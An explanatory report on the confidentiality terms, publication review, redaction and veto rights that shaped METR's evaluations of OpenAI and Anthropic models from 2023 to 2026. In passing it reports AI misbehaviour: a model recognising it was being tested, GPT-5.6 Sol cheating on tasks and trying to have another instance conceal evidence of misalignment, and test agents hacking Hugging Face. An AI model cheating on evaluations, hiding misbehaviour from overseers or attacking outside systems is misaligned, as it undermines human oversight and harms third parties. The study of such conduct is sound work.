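# METR's disclosures about confidentiality and company review of its AI evaluations

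## METR and the non-disclosure terms of its first evaluations, 2023 to mid-2025

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") is a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models. It says it aims to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of these models, and to publish the evidence. METR began as ARC Evals, part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Beth Barnes started the work there after she left OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022. The group announced in September 2023 that it planned to separate from ARC, and it took its present name that December, according to METR's *Updates*.

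Much of METR's work consists of pre-deployment evaluations, in which an outside party tests a model before its developer releases it. The evaluator has the model use a computer to do tasks in programming, machine learning or cybersecurity, and compares its results with those of skilled people. Only the developer can supply an unreleased model, and the conditions it sets determine how much METR can share of what it learns.

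### Access, money and secrecy

METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. Donations from foundations and individuals fund it, along with a small contract with the European AI Office, and it declines gifts that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. The companies do give it early access and free tokens (the units in which they meter model use), in amounts METR calls significant. A displeased company could therefore decline to share its next model, even though it doesn't fund METR's salaries. Barnes told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), that nothing obliged companies to give METR any access.

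Companies ask for a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that bars the evaluator from sharing non-public information, because early access can lead to leaks. In *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the blog AI Lab Watch, listed the risks as leaks about release dates, product features, what the model can do, and occasions on which it misbehaved. The last risk is awkward because evidence of misbehaviour is also what the public would most want from an evaluator.

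An evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement because it would otherwise usually have to wait for the model's release. It also needs to build a reputation for keeping secrets, or companies will not share them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes extensive precautions. METR sorts information into six levels of sensitivity and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model can read its output. Staff learn not to confirm even that METR has *no* access to something, because if they denied having access in one case and declined to comment in another, listeners could infer that METR had access in the second.

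Another rule allows staff to give opinions on AI companies based only on public information. They may point out that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, or compare two models' published results. Outside official communications, they should not say that no company has anything close to being able to do a given task. This rule would still limit what staff can say even if METR's NDAs were less strict.

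### Review, redaction and veto

An NDA leaves open what happens when the evaluator wants to publish a report. A company may hold any of three powers over the report, and a hypothetical case shows how much they differ. Suppose a company lends METR an unreleased model for three weeks. METR's draft report contains a conclusion (the model could not keep itself running for long on stolen servers), a score of 62% on a test anyone can download, and a secret the company shared to help METR interpret the score (the company had trained the model on transcripts from an older one).

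Publication review means that the company reads the draft before publication. If the company has no further power, METR publishes the conclusion, the score and the training detail unless it chooses to remove something. The company may dispute the conclusion, and METR may then decide to change a sentence, either because the argument is good or because METR would like to be invited back.

A redaction right lets a company have specified information removed from a report that will still be published. If the right covers trade secrets, for example, the public would see the conclusion and the score but not the training details. Whether this matters depends on how heavily the conclusion relied on the missing details, which readers cannot judge unless METR tells them.

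A veto allows the company to block the report or just its conclusion. The public might then see the 62% without METR's view of what it means, or see nothing and never learn that there was a report.

If the company alone decides what counts as confidential, a right to redact could come close to a veto, because the company could remove the reasoning behind the conclusion. Even an unused veto can influence the person writing the draft.

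### The pilots of 2023

In the first half of 2023, ARC Evals tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI had approached the group as part of its red teaming, in which outsiders try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. ARC Evals had access to several early versions of GPT-4 but could not fine-tune them (train them further for particular tasks). It never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged these limits in GPT-4's system card, the document on testing published alongside the model, and added that a reliable judgment would need experiments on the final version, with ARC's own fine-tuning.

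The publication terms were no better. Barnes told Filan that METR had worked under NDA with no official role in reporting anything, and could ask the companies afterwards for permission to publish related research. This resembles the veto more than any other power in the invented case, but it is stricter in one respect, because METR needed the company's agreement before publishing anything, whereas a company with a veto has to step in to stop a report.

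METR lists a report on GPT-4 and Claude dated 17 March 2023. By Barnes's account of the terms, the companies must have consented to its publication. Outsiders can infer little from that consent about what else the evaluators saw.

### The dispute over METR's role in 2024

In a May 2024 post, Stein-Perlman wrote that METR had evaluated GPT-4 and Claude 2 in early 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since. He was correcting a belief, held by many people in AI safety, that METR had continuing relationships with the big companies and saw their models before release. For both OpenAI and Anthropic, he wrote "currently nothing." Google DeepMind had shared two Gemini models with outside groups, apparently including the UK government's AI Safety Institute, but it left the safety training in place and did not allow fine-tuning.

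He also argued that red teaming is no substitute for evaluation. He estimated that a red-teamer with relevant expertise spends about ten hours probing a model, whereas an evaluation team brings a set of tests that took it some 10,000 hours to develop. Outside evaluation, he said, can improve a company's own assessment of risk, but it can make the company answerable to the public only if the evaluator is free to publish. METR did not have that freedom in the 2023 pilots.

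The replies on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, dealt mostly with why companies shared so little. Anthropic had complained that working with METR took significant engineering support. A commenter with first-hand knowledge of the arrangement blamed bad timing, saying that Anthropic was rebuilding its systems while the evaluators needed the model to stay running, and that both sides kept changing their contact people. In this commenter's view, sharing a model takes only the press of a button once the set-up exists, though the company has to trust the evaluator not to leak or to damage its reputation without good cause. The same commenter proposed that whenever ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR should have access too. Another commenter reported that an employee of one of the companies thought outside evaluators were slow and much worse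 than the company's own staff at drawing out a model's abilities. Another reader pointed out that the testers of Gemini 1.5 Pro had been able to switch off its safety filters, and Stein-Perlman corrected the post.

Stein-Perlman based his claim that METR had had no special access since 2023 on public information, which is unreliable on this point. Barnes told Filan that companies had given METR help, including credits, fine-tuning access and early models they shared without requesting a pre-deployment evaluation, and that she could not necessarily talk about all of it. Stein-Perlman was right that no continuing oversight existed, but outsiders could not determine how much METR had seen because of the NDAs.

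On 30 May 2024, Barnes (2024) wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that METR had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and that nobody should describe its work that way. She described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. Her reasons were that METR lacked the access for a proper evaluation, that nobody formally expected its results to inform the release decision, and that everything was under NDA, so METR had no "right or responsibility to disclose our findings to anyone outside the labs".

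METR had no right to warn the public on its own initiative if it found something alarming, and because it had no responsibility to do so either, its silence was not evidence that it had found nothing. Its presence at OpenAI and Anthropic should therefore not have reassured anyone. Barnes also quoted METR's website, where METR called for third-party evaluators with formal arrangements and guaranteed access, and admitted that it had neither. METR did not ask for a right to publish in that passage, but Barnes included one when she spoke to Filan that summer. She said that no one should think of METR as providing oversight until evaluators have both mandated access and permission to disclose something about the results.

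The clarification received 108 points and a single comment, according to the listing of posts by Barnes. A livelier exchange followed in another LessWrong thread, about Anthropic. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, had written that it urgently needed respected third parties to judge its safety claims and could not create them itself. One participant thought this let Anthropic off too lightly, since it could commit to giving METR better access before release and let METR publish on its findings. Barnes, answering a commenter named Zac, conceded part of the company's case. She said METR was short of staff and could not promise thorough evaluations at short notice to every leading developer. It was also wary of discouraging competitors by occupying the field, and of what she called "safety-wash", in which its name would reassure people without cause. But she considered the companies' willingness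 to share access and information a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity. Her best evidence was that steps requiring little effort were not happening either, such as having METR comment on a draft safety policy or placing one METR employee inside a company to observe.

### Barnes's own agreement with OpenAI

In the same weeks, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on a different kind of contract, which OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign. It required them never to disparage the company and to keep the agreement itself secret, and those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. A LessWrong post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), estimated that over 500 people might have signed, and drew attention to those who now worked on safety evaluations or AI policy. One of them was Barnes, who had signed the agreement and had founded METR, which evaluated OpenAI's models.

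She confirmed it in the comments. OpenAI had recently emailed her to say it would release her from the non-disparagement clause, though not from the whole agreement. She was unsure what legal force the email had, because the contract required both parties to sign any change. In 2021 she had made a binding pledge to donate 80% of her OpenAI holding, and in 2023 she had sold all her shares to limit any real or apparent conflict of interest with METR's work.

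Barnes wrote that signing the clause probably had some effect on her, mainly because she wanted companies to see her as someone who keeps agreements and can be trusted with secrets. She had always assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. Three other pressures seemed stronger to her: confidentiality agreements, the informal ways a company can make life harder for a critic or become less friendly towards a collaborator, and researchers' wish to be neutral experts instead of advocates.

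This is her own account of her motives, but the legal part is sound. An NDA already covered anything she had learned inside OpenAI or through METR's work there, so the non-disparagement clause could add a restriction only on criticism drawn from public information. One commenter doubted that such clauses constrained evaluators much, since people in those jobs already have professional reasons to avoid criticizing companies. The reply was that evaluators do sometimes feel compelled to speak out, and that an undisclosed personal incentive to stay silent is then a serious matter. That reply seems right, since secrecy about the clause seems to have done more harm than the clause itself by keeping outsiders from taking it into account.

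### The partnership reports of 2024 and early 2025

METR published reports on company models more often from August 2024. Its list marks seven as partnerships before the summer of 2025: GPT-4o, o1-preview, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7, and, in April 2025, o3 and o4-mini. Reports on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen from the same months are labelled "No company involvement". The labels show whether a developer cooperated, but not how much control it had over the text.

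The published details are mostly about time and access. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) says that METR tested the model on 77 tasks after the text version was released, and refers readers to METR's own report for the full results. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen noted that METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 in one week. The section on METR in OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) is more informative than most. It says that METR had seven days with an earlier version of the model, and that OpenAI shared some of its internal test results and helped METR interpret them. It does not mention whether OpenAI read METR's findings before publication or could have changed them.

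That omission became more important once METR had access to internal results. METR thought that checking a developer's own results was a promising way to evaluate models, and OpenAI wrote that the extra material had made METR's findings more robust. But internal results also contain information that a company has strong reason to keep out of a public report, whereas prompting a model reveals little that is secret beyond the model's behavior. Sharing those results therefore gives the company a stronger case for reviewing the text. When METR reported on GPT-5 in August 2025, it included a "Note on independence", and Lucas Sato of METR told readers on LessWrong what it had redacted.

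## OpenAI's right to approve METR's reports, August 2025 to June 2026

METR published its report on GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. METR later confirmed that OpenAI had reviewed the report before publication and that METR had not changed its conclusions after the review. OpenAI had shared more information with METR than it had for earlier models, and METR said in later notes that the report was reviewed because such information is sensitive.

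### What METR received for GPT-5

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5, and OpenAI shared all the background information METR asked for. In some tests METR could also read the model's reasoning traces, which the model writes before it answers. METR wanted the traces because a capable model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. An automated monitor built on OpenAI's o4-mini checked 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. When METR read the traces itself, it found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and once correctly identified the METR task it was working on.

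METR also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions that outside tests cannot settle. For example, METR asked whether OpenAI had suppressed any relevant abilities in the model, and whether OpenAI's researchers had evidence that contradicted METR's results. OpenAI answered no to both. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. In a post reproduced in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a review of the release, Barnes said that OpenAI deserved credit for sharing sensitive information, especially the reasoning traces.

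METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, sabotage AI development, strategically mislead its testers, or keep itself running outside human control. OpenAI provided part of the argument for these conclusions in confidence, so METR could not publish the whole argument.

On LessWrong, Sato listed what METR had redacted: further details and the exact language of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. He added that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone.

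The checklist's exact wording may matter because the value of an assurance can depend on one word. According to METR's published summary of OpenAI's answer, the company put no "direct" training pressure on GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning. That leaves open the possibility of indirect pressure, and readers cannot check whether the full answer addressed it. The missing context about the interim report could also matter because METR gave OpenAI that report six days before the release, so it bears on what the company knew when it went ahead.

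Sato also argued that this kind of review was reasonable because METR did not intend the report as a "robust formal oversight artifact". Barnes had taken the same position in 2024, when she wrote that METR had not audited anyone. This is a fair description of what METR had promised, but OpenAI summarised METR's conclusions in the system card under the heading of external evaluations and did not mention there that it had reviewed METR's report. OpenAI did include another of METR's caveats, which was that if METR had found serious risks, the best time to act would already have passed when METR received the model, because the risks also arise from a company's internal use and from theft.

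### The edit to the gpt-oss review

In October 2025 METR published a review of OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Before releasing the model, OpenAI had fine-tuned it to bring out dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity, to see whether a malicious user could push it past the "High" threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on such abilities. METR read OpenAI's methods and early results but did not test the model itself. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine.

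METR wrote that its NDA required it to submit the post to OpenAI for "review and approval", and that it made one material edit afterwards. The edit concerned one of METR's six most urgent recommendations, that OpenAI set out clear criteria for classifying a model as High. To show how OpenAI had responded, METR's draft of the post referred to differences between the published paper on the experiments and an earlier version that OpenAI had shown it. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers unpublished drafts confidential, and METR did so.

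The request was ordinary, since few organisations want reviewers to quote their drafts. But the edit concerned the one urgent recommendation that METR thought OpenAI had only partly addressed. OpenAI had told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but had not shared the thresholds or its reasoning. Comparing the two versions might have shown whether OpenAI had once planned to publish more about its criteria.

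In the published post, METR still states that OpenAI has not published clear criteria and asks the company to open its thresholds to outside scrutiny. The edit removed a piece of evidence but not the criticism, as one would expect from a review that dealt only with confidentiality. Even so, a confidentiality edit can unintentionally weaken a critical passage.

### An informal understanding and a legal right

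METR published its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, on 19 November 2025, and a much shorter one on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. Both begin with the same note on independence, which says that METR worked under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams "required review and approval of this post" because of the sensitive information the company had shared. In the footnotes to these notes, METR gives its plainest answer on whether a company could stop it from publishing.

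| | gpt-oss, October 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes after review | One material edit, which METR describes; same conclusions and takeaways | No change to conclusions, takeaways or tone, and none that METR "considered problematic" | As in November |
| Purpose of the review | Not stated | Confidentiality and intellectual property, by informal understanding | As in November |
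| OpenAI's power over conclusions | Not stated | Legal right to block those about risk that depend on non-public information | As in November |
| What METR could publish freely | Not stated | Parts that depended only on "access that is now public" | Parts that depended only on "information that is now public" |
| Status of the work | Not stated | A "pilot", not robust formal oversight | An "evaluation", not robust formal oversight |

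METR changed only two words in the footnote between November and June, so it had disclosed OpenAI's legal right to block some conclusions at least seven months before the Sol report. Sato had given the warning about oversight in nearly the same words in August 2025. After October, METR's notes no longer described particular edits. A statement that METR made no changes it considered problematic doesn't rule out changes it thought harmless. Readers can judge the gpt-oss edit for themselves, but not changes that METR doesn't describe.

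METR published only a summary of its work on Sol, but the switch from "access" to "information" is weak evidence that OpenAI held back the rest. In November, METR had attached almost the same sentence to a long report with details of its methods, the reasoning traces and the dates it received access. METR gave no reason in the Sol post for the shorter format.

The footnotes describe an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and would not be approving METR's conclusions about safety or risk. METR later wrote that OpenAI had "the legal right to block" any judgment about risk that METR could not support from public material alone. These statements are compatible because OpenAI can have a contractual right to block such judgments even if it has led METR to expect that it won't use that right.

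In a dispute, the contract would almost certainly prevail. METR could complain or stop working with OpenAI if the company broke the understanding, though the NDA might prevent METR from publicly explaining the dispute. If METR published over OpenAI's objection, it would breach the contract and probably lose access to future models. The two sides would also have little time to argue. METR gave OpenAI a preliminary version of the Codex-Max report on 14 November, five days before publication and two days after OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected its results.

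The understanding therefore depends on OpenAI wanting to keep METR's goodwill. OpenAI probably does want this, since a company benefits from an evaluator whose reports people believe, but readers cannot inspect or enforce the understanding. In practice, OpenAI could veto some of METR's conclusions, though not those METR could support with public information.

Even if both sides acted in good faith, a review confined to confidentiality could block a conclusion about risk. If one of OpenAI's answers to the checklist had alarmed METR, METR might have wanted to write that the model was too dangerous to use even inside the company. OpenAI could have sincerely objected that the passage revealed a confidential answer. Removing the answer and keeping the conclusion might not have helped, because readers who saw an alarming verdict next to ordinary test scores would infer that the answer had been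 bad.

METR defended the arrangement as a way to try out third-party evaluation without the "additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship". This defense has some merit. METR learned things about GPT-5 that it might have spent months negotiating for under a more formal agreement, and OpenAI reported that METR was much more confident in its conclusions than in earlier pre-deployment evaluations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that OpenAI signed more formal agreements with METR and three other assessors in November 2026. Until then, METR had more information, but OpenAI could stop METR from publishing the conclusions it drew from that information.

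### Which conclusions OpenAI could have blocked

METR estimated that Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning it would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR could measure this on a model the public could soon use, so OpenAI could do little to block the number by withholding approval. To conclude that six more months of development along the existing trend would pose low risk, METR also had to rely on reasoning traces and on unverified assurances from OpenAI that it assumed were true.

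One of those assurances relies on confidential information that METR did not reveal. METR projected how capable OpenAI's models might become by April 2026, and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using equally capable models internally for some time before release. METR set this allowance at 60 days, and did so before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject, so the figure revealed nothing confidential. OpenAI then shared confidential information that made METR more confident in its upper bound of 20 hours for the time horizon. In its table of assurances, METR wrote only that OpenAI had shared confidential information related to its assumptions. Readers can tell that METR found the information reassuring, but they cannot check it.

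METR depended on OpenAI's information even more when it assessed Sol, because its own measurement was unreliable. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust, so it used the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research tasks.

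METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported misbehaviour during internal use, including the model's attempts to have another instance conceal evidence of misalignment. It reasoned that monitoring good enough to catch these incidents would probably catch worse ones. METR learned of the incidents from OpenAI, so the argument depends on what the company chose to share, and OpenAI could have blocked the conclusion if the incidents had remained confidential.

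The same passages are the best evidence that OpenAI kept to the informal understanding. A communications team free to decide what was published would hardly have chosen to say that the company's new model cheats at a record rate and conceals misbehaviour. But none of METR's reports on GPT-5, Codex-Max and Sol concluded that the model posed a serious risk of the kinds METR had assessed. OpenAI therefore did not have to approve a finding in these reports that a model it was about to release was dangerous, which is when it would have most reason to use its legal right.

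Outsiders might not know if OpenAI had blocked a report. The dated list in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* has no partnership report on an OpenAI model between November 2025 and June 2026. This gap has many possible ordinary explanations and is not evidence that OpenAI blocked anything, although a blocked report could leave the same gap.

### OpenAI's account of its terms

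OpenAI published its own description of these arrangements, *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), on 19 November 2025, the same day as METR's Codex-Max report. Consistent with METR's account, OpenAI says it reviews and approves what outside assessors publish about their work. One of the contract excerpts in the appendix requires prior written approval.

METR described OpenAI's review as a check for confidentiality and intellectual property, but OpenAI wrote that it checks for "both confidentiality and factual accuracy", and gave METR's GPT-5 report as an example of work it had reviewed for both. Correcting a wrong date is harmless, but a review for accuracy could also cover whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. A company that can withhold approval over accuracy could contest METR's answer to that question without claiming a right to approve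 conclusions about risk. Neither METR nor OpenAI explained who would decide if they disagreed about the facts.

The contract excerpts are also more restrictive in places than METR's footnotes suggest. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative and does not say which assessors agreed to them, so METR's contract may differ. One excerpt makes all outputs of unreleased models confidential, including outputs of unreleased versions of a public model. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of Sol and a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards). If OpenAI never released the railfree version, METR would have needed written permission under this clause to report that version's outputs, even after Sol was public.

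Another excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential. An assessor who signed that clause would need OpenAI's consent even to tell readers that the company could block a conclusion. OpenAI evidently did not insist on such secrecy with METR, since it approved posts in which METR disclosed that OpenAI had this power, and it chose to publish the excerpts.

Another excerpt, which seems to come from a different contract, is closer to METR's account because it lets researchers publish results from a publicly available version of the model. It also ends most confidentiality obligations two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets. If METR's agreement contains the same clause, METR could start publishing some of what it learned about GPT-5 in the summer of 2027, though OpenAI might well argue that details of how it trains its models are trade secrets.

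## Redaction statements in METR's risk reviews, October 2025 to August 2026

In 2025 METR also began to review risk reports, in which a company makes its own case about the dangers of its models. In these reviews METR mainly judges the company's argument instead of testing the model, so what the company cuts from the public version matters a great deal. Anthropic let METR read the full text of its first such report and asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts.

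### The pilot review of October 2025

Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed, with reservations about some of the reasoning. METR had read the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the internal evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 fell below one of the company's autonomy thresholds. Anthropic's staff also answered questions in writing and on calls.

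Anthropic had removed technical details about how it filters training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. It marked each cut where it occurred. METR considered whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the cuts small, and justified because the details would plausibly have helped competitors.

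METR recommended summarizing one piece of redacted evidence, which supported Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. The final report states that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure of the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. According to METR, this estimate and some details about Opus 4.1 were the only redacted material that affected its assessment.

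METR could not directly verify the estimate either. Anthropic explained some of its method, but METR had to trust the result. METR had sent Anthropic an assurance checklist similar to the one it sent OpenAI about GPT-5, and it tried to check other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's replies. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but METR interviewed only one employee before finishing the review, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR acknowledged that it had assumed good faith on many claims and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to manipulate the review.

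The access exposed one mistake. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning traces. Such pressure could teach a model to hide its thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could not publish Anthropic's checklist answers, but it described the episode and disclosed that there had been some pressure to hide misaligned reasoning. Anthropic had already published related information about Opus 4, which made the disclosure easier to allow.

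Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a mutual NDA and an informal understanding like the one METR had with OpenAI. Anthropic made no changes. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* says the report team largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern, and preferred to publish rather than wait for consensus.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones. Anthropic fixed many of them before the final version, which listed nine minor issues and three significant ones. Readers could not see the original list.

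### Critical reviews under a veto

On 12 March 2026, METR (2026) published two assessments of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. The first covered the text METR received on 11 February, and the second covered a version Anthropic revised after reading METR's draft. METR told readers to rely on the first. METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones from the second, and listed them in an appendix to the first so readers could see what it had originally thought.

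In the first of these documents, the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR judged five redactions and accepted them all, with minor objections. Anthropic had withheld four passages as intellectual property, and METR noted that one of them was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. METR also thought Anthropic could publish some of the information in one redacted passage with little downside. METR was evidently able to dispute Anthropic's stated reasons in public.

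METR also stated that Anthropic had a "general ability to veto" the review. In October, METR had mentioned only publication review and the informal understanding. It cited a mutual NDA both times, so Anthropic may well have had the same power in October. Anthropic agreed to let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. This made the veto harder to use quietly, because people could ask why if an announced review never appeared.

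METR reworded its description of one minor issue during publication review to reveal less about how Anthropic's training changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It said none of its major conclusions depended on what it had removed.

In May 2026 METR published a harsher review under the same terms. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have counted in favour of Anthropic's conclusion.

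Anthropic contacted five employees to clarify their initial, higher answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR wrote that the company had miscounted a missing response as a negative one. METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports of such automation after months of public use.

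METR again wrote a second version to account for expected corrections. That version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, omits the criticism of the miscount but keeps METR's verdict on the evidence. Anthropic had the power to veto both documents but redacted neither. METR said it wanted future publication reviews to cover only redactions, with no general veto.

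The May review is good evidence that Anthropic did not use its veto to suppress ordinary criticism. Anthropic let METR publicly correct the company's account of its own survey, using information the company had supplied in confidence. But METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk in all of these reviews, so Anthropic, like OpenAI, had not yet had to approve a finding that its model was dangerous. METR wrote that without the outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have rated some issues as critical if the answers had not satisfied it. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have approved that review. A published review also does not show whether the veto influenced what METR wrote.

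METR's statement that "no redactions happened" applies only to METR's own text. Anthropic's section on automated research had no marked redactions for METR to judge, but it relied heavily on private evidence that Anthropic had summarised or left out. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold this evidence.

### What METR's staff may say

Official reports matter more because METR's staff can say so little elsewhere. In February 2026, METR described its confidentiality rules, which include six levels and animal codenames. Staff use a model's codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it is, and refer to its developer by a name such as the "playful-panda lab". New employees practise answering sensitive questions in mock conversations. METR warns them about calendar entries that a meeting-room display might reveal, and about betting on public prediction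 markets when they may have inside knowledge. It also keeps a log of slips and near misses.

These rules protect the companies' trade secrets and release plans, which helps METR keep its access. The main drawback comes from the rule that staff comment on AI companies only from public information. If a METR researcher learns in confidence that a company has exaggerated how well it monitors its models, the researcher cannot say so in an interview unless public evidence shows it. METR could put the criticism in an official report, but the company might have the right to review or even block that report.

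As a result, some of the best-informed outsiders have to talk as if they knew no more than anyone else. Secrecy also limits checking within METR. At first only a small team could read Anthropic's pilot report, although METR could later share information about it with the rest of its core staff. METR probably could not drop the rule against speaking from private knowledge, because if staff sometimes did so, listeners would start to draw conclusions from what they said and what they avoided.

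### The Frontier Risk Report and silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assesses the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. METR obtained better publication terms for this report, and none of the four companies had the right to approve it. A month later, however, OpenAI still had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

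Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning traces, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and could have details removed or made anonymous. METR wrote the public report within those limits. A week before the planned publication date, it sent the companies a draft, which it described as a notice and not a request for approval. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

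METR also offered each company a silent exit, meaning it could withdraw without public notice, for any reason, until it approved any of its non-public information for the report. The private reports came before this approval, so a company could apparently read METR's conclusions about it and then leave. A company could not exit silently after giving this approval or after seeing the draft of the public report. A silent exit could not stop METR from publishing on the other companies, but it could work much like a veto over the assessment of the company that left.

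Readers cannot tell from the executive summary whether a fifth company joined and then left. METR would also have had a reason not to announce that every company had stayed, because readers would then draw conclusions if it did not say so the next time.

The report opens with a redaction summary statement. In it, METR says that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. If they had, METR would have issued a "qualified" statement, with an explicit reservation. METR noted redactions only if it considered them *highly* relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgment. The companies also removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported METR's key claims, and METR did not mark these in the text. An unqualified statement therefore means that METR believes its conclusions hold up without the missing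 material, though some of the most persuasive examples may be gone.

METR overstated the companies' lack of control when it wrote, in a post reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* (2026), that they "had no editorial control". A company that can remove examples from a report has some control over it, as METR's longer description shows.

METR said that its need for good relationships with companies had influenced the process. This need was one reason it offered silent exit, and it led METR to set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR said it still stood by its claims and conclusions.

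It is normal to leave out claims one cannot defend, but METR may have been less strict with flattering claims, and it did not say whether it applied the same test to them. Avoiding comparisons probably hurt readers more than these omissions did. Readers will struggle to find out which of the four companies monitors its agents worst, and that company faces less pressure to improve.

METR's confidence in its overall conclusions is still reasonable, because they concern the industry as a whole and a missing detail about one company would seldom overturn them. The report is a weaker guide to any single company. One commenter on METR's post thought the admissions showed that METR needs the companies more than they need it. METR said that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

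### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came out on 26 August with almost the same redaction statement as the Frontier Risk Report. According to the statement, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions "except where explicitly noted".

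OpenAI had agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on how to describe each redaction, and METR used the statement at the top to say whether anything important was redacted without an agreed description.

This right to redact was unusually broad in practice. The investigators relied on OpenAI's internal records, so OpenAI could have removed most of their findings, and readers would have had to rely on the redaction statement to learn of it. By contrast, when METR tests a public model, it can get much of its evidence without the company's help.

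The redactions the investigators described were fairly modest. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. These paraphrases can convey the substance, but readers cannot check them against the original. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of one agent's name.

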